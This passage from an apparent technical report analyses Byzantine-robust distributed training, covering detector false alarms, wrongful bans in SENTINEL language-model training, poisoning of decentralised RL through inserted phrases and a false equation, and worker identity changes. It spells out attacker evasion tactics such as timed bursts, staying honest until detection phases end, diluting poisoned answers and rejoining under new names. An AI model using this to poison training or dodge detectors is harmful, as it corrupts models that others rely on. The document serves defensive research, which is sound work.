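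A robust rule can discard useful honest gradients even when all workers' data come from the same distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits with 16 workers and no attackers. They made each class half as common as the one before, shuffled the images evenly among the workers, and had each worker use one image per round. In a typical round, about eight workers drew the most common class, four drew the second most common, and four drew from the other eight classes. The median and geometric median followed the majority of gradients and ignored those from the rare classes. Accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the data in the two most common classes. Models trained with Krum also learned only common classes, while those trained with centered clipping or the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

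A longer record would help in this experiment because every worker occasionally draws rare classes, so the differences between workers average out. If each worker held only one class, the differences would be steady and add up in a running sum, so a longer record would not help.

As the earlier example with sixteen workers showed, no test can tell honest workers with unusual data from attackers that imitate them. If a test removes such workers 90% of the time when they are attackers, it also removes them 90% of the time when they are honest.

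The same ambiguity limits the accuracy of methods that remove nobody. Suppose every worker's loss has a curvature of 1, and a fraction α of the workers have their minimum at a distance a from the others' minimum. The best model is at the others' minimum if these workers are attackers, and αa away from it if they are honest. Whatever model the server chooses, it is at least αa/2 from the best one in one of the two cases, which is 0.1 for two workers in ten and a = 1. In that case the gradient has a squared length of at least α²a²/4. If all the workers are honest, the mean squared distance between their gradients and the average is ζ² = α(1 − α)a². The unavoidable squared gradient is therefore at least

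αζ² / (4(1 − α))

This error has the same order as the limit that Gorbunov and colleagues cite for private data. Averaging over more batches reduces random noise but leaves ζ unchanged, so longer training does not remove the error. The same ambiguity explains the earlier result on label poisoning, that the plain mean can match the best possible order of error when data differ greatly between workers.

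Honest workers with bad data are a further complication. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) calls them unreliable clients and tries to distinguish them from attackers using their past gradients. A phone with wrongly labelled photographs is honest under this report's definition because it follows the procedure, so removing it counts as a false exclusion even if the model improves without it.

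### Error rates of federated-learning detectors

In FLDetector, a history-based method for federated learning, the server predicts each worker's next update from its previous one and an estimate of how gradients vary with the model's parameters. A worker's suspicion score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds, ten in the version that *FedSECA* (2024) describes. If the scores seem to form more than one group, the server splits the workers into two groups and keeps the one with the lower scores.

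FLDetector's prediction works poorly when workers' data differ. According to *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this is because FLDetector uses a single estimate of the loss's curvature for every worker, and no single estimate fits workers with very different data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found the prediction inaccurate in many cases and attributed this to differences in data.

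Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, measured how many honest workers FLDetector and other detectors flag. They trained image classifiers on five datasets, with 100 to 400 workers that held different mixtures of classes. One set of runs had no attackers, so every flagged worker was a false alarm. The table gives the average share of workers flagged per round.

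| Detector | Lowest share on any dataset | Highest share on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 32% | 48% |
| FLAME | 35% | 44% |
| FedREDefense | 7% | 26% |
| FLTrust | 11% | 25% |
| FreqFed | 11% | 19% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3% | 14% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 8% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 2% |

Dou and colleagues designed the detector SafeFL-CL. The server uses the sequence of models from early training to generate artificial data, measures each worker's loss on these data, and keeps the workers whose losses fall in the largest cluster.

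FLDetector flagged fewer honest workers when 30% of the workers were malicious than when none were, between 0% and 35% depending on the attack and dataset. (Dou and colleagues seem to have swapped their columns for honest workers flagged and attackers missed, since their overall accuracy figures add up only if the columns are switched.) This is probably because attackers form a real second group, whereas without them any split divides the honest workers.

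Dou and colleagues also tested SafeFL-ML, a variant that flags every worker whose loss is above the median. It should flag about half of the workers in every round, so its detection accuracy without attackers should be about 50%, but they report 92% to 99%. Their exact percentages warrant caution because of this discrepancy and because they were testing rivals to their own method.

Dou and colleagues ignored a flagged worker's update only for the current round. They explain that attackers may behave honestly in some rounds and that permanent removal could exclude honest workers. The number of honest workers permanently removed would depend on whether the detector keeps flagging the same ones, which cannot be determined from the averages. At a false-alarm rate of 35%, permanent removal would exclude 35% of the honest workers if the detector always flagged the same ones, and almost 99% within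 ten rounds if its errors were independent from round to round.

A server can remove fewer honest workers by mistake if it waits for better evidence, but by then the attack has already succeeded. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which looks for the workers responsible after an attack has caused a particular input to be misclassified. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest workers, while a simpler version that used only the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of them.

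### Wrongful bans in language-model training

SENTINEL, the system that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested on language models, relies on trusted machines called verifiers. In every step, each verifier updates its running average m of the messages that pass between layers:

new m = β · m + (1 − β) · (mean of the current messages)

Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0.9 for the layers' outputs and 0.8 for the gradients that workers pass back. The verifier measures how far each worker's message is from the average in four ways, including the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any distance differs from the recent median by at least k times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the distances are normally distributed, the conventional k = 1.5 would flag 4.3% of honest messages, so SENTINEL adjusts k during training to keep false alarms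 below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

A false-alarm rate of even 1% per step would be too high if a single alarm led to a ban. SENTINEL reduces this risk with a usual limit of five violations, and it lowers a worker's count by one after 100 clean steps in a row. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of steps, the system would still ban an honest worker after about 900 steps on average. At a rate of 0.1%, the average would be about ten million steps, because the count would nearly always return to zero between alarms. Counting violations therefore protects honest workers very well from rare, scattered false alarms, but gives little protection to those the test flags often.

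One attacker can also make honest workers look malicious. A false output from an early layer changes the inputs of every later layer, so honest workers may send abnormal results. When a verifier flags a worker, it signals later verifiers to treat further anomalies in that batch as consequences of the first one.

The next table shows results for attackers that used a mixture of methods. The counts of honest workers are the smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages Dolatabadi and colleagues report.

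| Model and dataset | Attackers caught | Malicious share of those banned | Honest workers banned | Final loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters, C4 | 92.3% | 83.7% | 7 | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters, FineWeb | 92.3% | 81.8% | 8 | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| Llama-3, 0.6 billion parameters, OpenWebText | 87.2% | 91.9% | 3 | 3.784 | 3.778 |
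| Llama-4, 0.4 billion parameters, FineWeb-EDU | 92.3% | 73.5% | 13 | 3.617 | 3.628 |

These wrongful bans had no clear effect on the final loss, probably because many other workers held the same layers and drew from the same data. The final loss does not measure the harm to the honest owners of the banned machines, who would lose income in a network that pays for computing power.

The worst result came with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, when attackers sent outputs that were 100 steps old. SENTINEL caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious. Three of the eight workers in each stage (the group that holds the same layers) were malicious, also 37.5%, so banning everyone in those stages would have produced the same two scores. The final loss was 3.774, compared with 3.723 under an attack in which SENTINEL made no mistakes. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge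 that the false-positive rate needs improvement.

The running average helps keep wrongful bans down. When Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced it with the average of the current step, the system still caught every attacker, but only 23% of the banned workers were malicious, about the same as if workers were banned at random. The final loss was 6.248 instead of 3.826, and the wrongful bans probably caused much of the increase.

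The second experiment used only one of the four distances at a time. With one distance, between 40% and 75% of banned workers were malicious, compared with 84% with all four, even though adding tests normally adds false alarms. A single distance missed more attackers in most cases, and the remaining attackers could keep disturbing the honest workers after them. In this kind of training, a test that misses attackers can therefore also cause honest workers to be banned.

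SENTINEL wrongly flagged many honest workers if it started checking before about step 1,000, while the messages were still changing quickly. False positives also rose sharply when more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked together.

### Judges that reject correct answers

In decentralised reinforcement learning, workers exchange written answers instead of gradients. Each worker's model answers a set of questions, the workers score the shared answers, and the models learn to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that a malicious worker can send answers that reach the right result but contain something harmful. One attack inserted an irrelevant phrase, and another inserted the equation 2 + 2 = 5. Honest models learned to copy these insertions because the scoring rule checks only the format and the final result.

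One defence used a separate language model to judge every answer and set the score to zero if the judge found a problem. Several judges were tested on poisoned answers and on correct solutions from GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Honest answers rejected | Answers with the phrase accepted | Answers with the false equation accepted |
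|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 25% | 3.75% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 14B, without step-by-step reasoning | 5% | 86% | 19% |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen 32B | 4% | 37% | 1.2% |

The judge that caught the inserted phrase most often also rejected the highest share of honest answers. The largest judge rejected only 4% of honest answers but often missed the phrase, possibly because it focused on the mathematics. These 2025 results come from fairly small models, so current judges may make fewer errors of both kinds.

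Rejecting a correct answer does more harm than discarding it, because the training method compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. Suppose twelve answers are all correct, but the judge rejects three, scoring them 0 and the others 1. The scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each accepted answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73, so training makes the model less likely to give three correct answers.

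Filtering out answers with unusual scores would be worse still. Blagoev and colleagues point out that early in training, a model depends on the few answers that happen to be right. If only one answer in twelve is correct, its score is an outlier. Removing it leaves only scores of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

The judge only rejects individual answers, but the server could use its record of rejections to ban workers. An honest worker that submits 20 answers to the 14B judge would have about five rejected, while a worker that inserts the phrase every time would have about 19 rejected. If the judge's errors were independent, banning workers with at least 12 rejections out of 20 would remove only about one honest worker in a thousand. However, the errors may not be independent, because a judge may consistently reject answers written in one worker's style. An attacker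 could also poison only one answer in five, lowering its rejection rate to 39%. The server would then need several hundred answers from each worker to reliably distinguish that rate from an honest worker's 25%.

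## Workers that change their behaviour or identity

A worker's record is no longer useful if the worker changes its behaviour or its name. An honest worker can turn malicious, a faulty one can recover, and a banned attacker can rejoin under a new name.

Most of the proofs so far assume that the set of Byzantine workers is fixed for the whole run. This still covers a worker that turns malicious halfway through, because a Byzantine worker may behave honestly for any length of time, so that worker counts as Byzantine from the first round. The assumption becomes a problem when many workers are faulty at different times. Suppose each of 100 workers has a 1% chance of breaking down in any one pass over the data. Only a few are faulty at any moment, but over 140 passes about 75 of them break down at least once. A fixed set of Byzantine workers would have to include all of these, which is a large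 majority, so the guarantees no longer apply.

### Honest at first, then malicious

When the running sum covers every round, an attacker that behaves honestly at first can then attack for longer before it is detected. In the one-parameter example, a worker with a bias of 0.3 crosses the threshold of 4√t after 178 rounds. If it behaves honestly for 10,000 rounds first, the threshold rises to 400, and the worker needs about 1,425 biased rounds to cross it.

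The five-pass burst attack on ByzantineSGD, described earlier, exploits this allowance. Allen-Zhu and colleagues first ran ordinary training to measure how far an honest worker's sum strays over a complete run. The server's threshold must be at least that high to avoid removing honest workers. The attackers then made their own sums stray that far in only five passes.

In the one-parameter example, a run of 70,000 rounds gives an attacker a total bias allowance of about 1,058. The attacker can spread this evenly, at 0.015 per round, or concentrate it in a burst of five passes (2,500 rounds), at 0.42 per round. The neural network in the experiment never recovered from a burst early or late in training. When the burst came mid-training, after the first reduction in the learning rate, accuracy fell to the level of guessing within one pass, and training diverged within three.

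SafeguardSGD limits bursts by restarting its sums. In the same example, the allowance is 89 for a window of one pass (500 rounds) and 219 for a window of six passes. An attacker can use one allowance just before a restart and another just after it, but two allowances from the longer window total 438, less than half of 1,058. Restarting also means that, ignoring noise, the one-pass window detects a bias of 0.3 within about 476 rounds, however long the worker was honest beforehand.

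Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this with attackers that behaved honestly for half a pass through the data and then began the variance attack. The attackers' sums looked like those of honest workers until the attack began, and the server detected the attackers soon afterwards.

A recomputation check doesn't need a window of past behaviour, because it tests a single gradient on its own. Designs with a single detection phase, such as DRSGD-ByMI, are the most exposed, because an attacker only has to behave honestly until that phase ends.

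### Failing for a time and recovering

Permanently excluding a worker is wasteful when its fault is temporary. Suppose a machine starts sending wrong gradients at pass 22 of 140 and works properly again from pass 32. A server that removes it for good loses 108 passes of correct gradients, and the model can no longer learn from any data that only that machine holds.

The variant of SafeguardSGD that readmits everyone avoids most of this loss. It clears its list of suspects every three passes with one window and every six with two. With six-pass windows, the machine in the example would return briefly at passes 24 and 30, fail the test both times, and return for good at pass 36. The variant also copes with an honest and a Byzantine worker that swap names, if they swap when the list is cleared. Dorfman and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect changes only at those moments.

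Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried readmission under the variance attack and found that both versions still trained well, so training could tolerate readmission under this attack. They don't describe a run in which a faulty worker recovered, so the experiment doesn't measure how much readmission helps.

The drawback of readmission is that the server has to catch the same attackers repeatedly. Catching them takes up to 150 rounds each time, so they are active for up to 10% of the run if the server readmits them every three passes (1,500 rounds), and up to 5% if it does so every six. With four attackers among ten workers and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, a plain mean would move by 0.12 standard deviations in every round. Excluding the attackers and readmitting them every six passes reduces the average to at most 0.006, but this small shift continues for as long as training does.

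Readmission would be much more harmful under a stronger attack, because clearing the list of excluded workers every six passes gives each attacker 23 extra chances in 140 passes to get a gradient into the model. Readmission is therefore safe only if the server also limits how much damage a worker can do in a single round.

### Why free changes make convergence impossible

If the Byzantine set can change completely in every round, no algorithm is guaranteed to converge. In the earlier example with 200 workers, a server that tracked names could distinguish the two problems only because honest workers in the second problem never sent x − 5.

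Now suppose the attacker in the second problem can choose new Byzantine workers in every round. It picks about eight at random and has them send x − 5. Over a long run, every worker sends x − 5 in about 4% of rounds, just as in the first problem, where everyone is honest. Records of what each worker sent are then no more useful than a list of the values without names. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound for methods without memory applies to every algorithm in this case. Their proof requires at least about 60 Byzantine workers in each round for a run of a million rounds.

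Methods without memory require only a limit on the number of Byzantine workers in each round, but the lower bound applies to them even when the set of Byzantine workers is fixed. A method can beat this bound only if it uses history and the workers stay the same for long enough to make that history useful.

### Short histories in DynaBRO

Dorfman and colleagues designed DynaBRO, presented at ICML 2024, to use as little history as possible, so the server keeps no information about workers between rounds. Within a round, each worker computes several gradients on the same model, and the server averages each worker's gradients. Most rounds are short, so a change of identity usually affects only a few gradients.

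The method is called multi-level Monte Carlo, and a round works as follows:

1. The server draws a random whole number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients. The server takes three averages for each worker: the first gradient alone, the first half of the gradients, and all of them.
3. The server applies a robust aggregator to each of the three sets of averages. Call the results a (single gradients), b (half) and c (all).
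4. It updates the model with a + 2^J · (c − b). If 2^J is larger than the number of rounds in the run, it uses a alone.

Larger batches contain less noise, so attackers can't disguise malicious gradients as easily and the aggregator's output is closer to the true gradient. The formula gives the server the benefit of very large batches on average, although the server rarely requests one. Suppose the true gradient is 1, and attackers pull the aggregator's output down to 0.7 on average when each worker sends one gradient. Suppose also that this error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, and the largest batch allowed is 16.

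| J | Probability | Gradients used per worker | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1.051 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1.197 |
| 5 or more | 1/16 | 1 | 0.700 |

The probability-weighted average of the updates is 0.925, the same value the aggregator would give if every worker computed 16 gradients in every round. Here each worker computes only about four on average. In a run of a million rounds, the largest batch is 524,288 gradients and the average is about 19. That average is a short history compared with the roughly 1,000 rounds that worker momentum covers in theory for a run of that length, but it is also about 19 times the usual work per round.

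The factor 2^J becomes dangerous if a worker turns Byzantine partway through a long round. With J = 10, it multiplies any false difference between b and c by 1,024. DynaBRO therefore has a fail-safe filter that compares b and c. If they differ by more than noise from honest workers can explain, the server drops the correction and uses only a. The limit on this difference shrinks like 1/√(2^J).

Let s be the number of rounds in which the Byzantine set changes partway through. Changes between rounds do no harm, because the server keeps nothing that they could make misleading. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the noise, Dorfman and colleagues proved that the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most of order

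√((α + 1/n)/T) + (α + 1/n) · s/T

when the server uses one of the best robust aggregators. The first term is the rate for a fixed Byzantine set. The second is no larger as long as s is at most of order √T, and it still goes to zero if s grows more slowly than T. With 100 workers, α = 0.1 and a million rounds, the first term is 0.00033. The second is 0.00011 for 1,000 changes and 0.011 for 100,000. An attacker that changes the set after every gradient affects every round, so the second term never shrinks, as the impossibility result requires.

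The proof makes the same assumptions about honest workers' data and errors as SafeguardSGD's. A version of DynaBRO that doesn't need to know α tolerates fewer changes before its convergence rate worsens. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether that loss is unavoidable.

### Momentum and changing attackers

Worker momentum averages gradients over many steps, so a worker that has become honest again keeps sending an average that contains its old false gradients. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that uses this to bias the averages of all the workers at once. The attack needs only about √T changes of identity, a number that DynaBRO can withstand. They don't know whether a filter like DynaBRO's could protect momentum.

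One experiment compared DynaBRO with momentum on handwritten digits, using 17 workers. Eight were Byzantine and flipped the signs of their gradients, and every K rounds a new random set of eight took over. DynaBRO's accuracy was about the same for every K from 5 upwards. Momentum with β = 0.9 still worked well at K = 20 but got worse when the Byzantine set changed more often. With β = 0.99, which makes its memory ten times as long, momentum failed even at K = 100. All methods computed the same total number of gradients, so DynaBRO had no advantage from its larger batches.

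Permanent exclusion would not work in this test, because a server that caught and banned every attacker would soon have no workers left. After five random draws, on average fewer than one of the 17 workers would never have been Byzantine.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, each of which could turn Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds. When each worker had a 1% chance per round of turning Byzantine and stayed that way for ten rounds, about a tenth of the workers were Byzantine at any moment, and momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. When the attacks lasted 50 rounds, or began five times as often, a third or more of the workers were Byzantine on average, and sometimes over half, and DynaBRO did much better. The advantage of a short memory therefore depended on how many workers were Byzantine as well as on whether they changed. These experiments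 left out the fail-safe filter, so they don't show how well it works.

### Overlapping work

The impossibility result depends on noise in honest gradients, which attackers can imitate. If all honest workers sent exactly the same vector, the server could take the majority in each round, regardless of which workers were Byzantine in the previous one. DRACO works this way, computing 2αn + 1 copies of every gradient.

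*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding compromise called LAD, which allows a different Byzantine set in every round. Every worker receives the whole dataset, divided into n subsets. In each round, the server randomly assigns k subsets to each worker, so that k workers cover each subset. Each worker sends the average of its k gradients, and the server combines the messages with a robust aggregator. The server keeps no history, because a worker that is honest now may have sent false gradients earlier.

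The overlap brings honest messages closer together. Let ζ² be the mean squared distance between the gradient of one subset and the average over all subsets. The expected squared distance between an honest message and that average is then at most

ζ² · (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

For 100 workers, this is ζ² when k = 1, 0.19ζ² when k = 5, and 0.04ζ² when k = 20. At k = 100 it is zero, because every honest worker computes the full gradient. Li and colleagues proved that the attackers contribute nothing to the final error in that case, but each worker then does as much computation as a machine training alone. For smaller k, their bound includes an error that more training does not remove.

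In a test on linear regression with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, LAD came very close to DRACO's training loss with 20 subsets per worker, where DRACO required 41. Each subset was a single data point and the model was linear, so the saving may be different for a neural network. Like recomputation, LAD cannot be used with private data.

### Returning under a new name

Banning an attacker achieves little if it can rejoin under a new identity. In an open network, it can also use many identities at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. One person with a single computer could then outvote everyone else. BTARD's basic protocol avoids the problem by starting with a list of workers and never adding to it.

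Gorbunov and colleagues propose that new workers prove they have done honest work before joining. A newcomer computes gradients on the batches the protocol assigns and publishes the gradients' hashes, but the other workers leave its gradients out of the average. It also can't combine other workers' gradients or act as a validator. Randomly chosen validators recompute some of its gradients, and it becomes trusted after A approvals. One false or missing hash leads to a ban, even after the worker becomes trusted.

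This ties an attacker's influence to its computing power. Suppose an attacker splits one machine evenly between two names. Each name can then submit an honest gradient only half the time, so with A = 10 it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten checks. The attacker can expect 0.002 trusted names, compared with one if it uses the whole machine for a single name. The chance that both names pass is about one in a million.

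The attacker can do slightly better than this, because a Byzantine validator can approve its target without doing the calculation and spend the time saved on supporting another identity. The scheme therefore requires the attacker's share of the total computing power to be somewhat below one half. The argument also assumes that faking or reusing a gradient takes at least as much computation as calculating it. Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic and prove convergence only for a fixed list of workers.

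Honest newcomers pay the same price as attackers. With n trusted workers and m validators per round, collecting A approvals from honest validators takes about

A · n / (m(1 − α))

rounds. For 100 workers, ten validators, α = 0.05 and A = 10, that is about 105 rounds of work that the model never uses. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a wait long enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before the attackers can return. They estimate that 10% of the training time is ample when almost half the workers are Byzantine, and that 1% is enough when about a fifth are. In their image experiment of 25,000 steps, 10% would be 2,500 steps. A volunteer who could spare a computer for only that long would contribute nothing.

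Newcomers may have to wait to begin, because the network considers at most half as many untrusted workers as trusted ones and puts the rest in a queue. An attacker could lengthen the queue with identities it doesn't intend to run. The rule about missing hashes also disadvantages honest machines with poor connections, which have to start again after a single missing hash.

Even so, a banned attacker can return by doing the honest work again, so the total damage no longer has a fixed limit. In the earlier example with sixteen workers, an attacker sends about 27 false gradients before it is caught. If it then has to work honestly for 2,500 rounds, the wait limits its attacks to about 1% of rounds. Clipping has to keep the model usable during these attacks, and it can't be relaxed later because banned attackers can return.

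Karimireddy and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. Registration wastes no computation, and it works for phones with private data, whose gradients nobody else can recompute. It also stops an attacker with many computers from using them to gain more influence, provided that each person can register only once. However, someone has to check identities, and volunteers have to give up their anonymity. Checking identities takes almost no effort for a company that trains on its own machines, but an open network may have no authority that everyone trusts to do it. An attacker can also take over a registered phone and exploit its good reputation.
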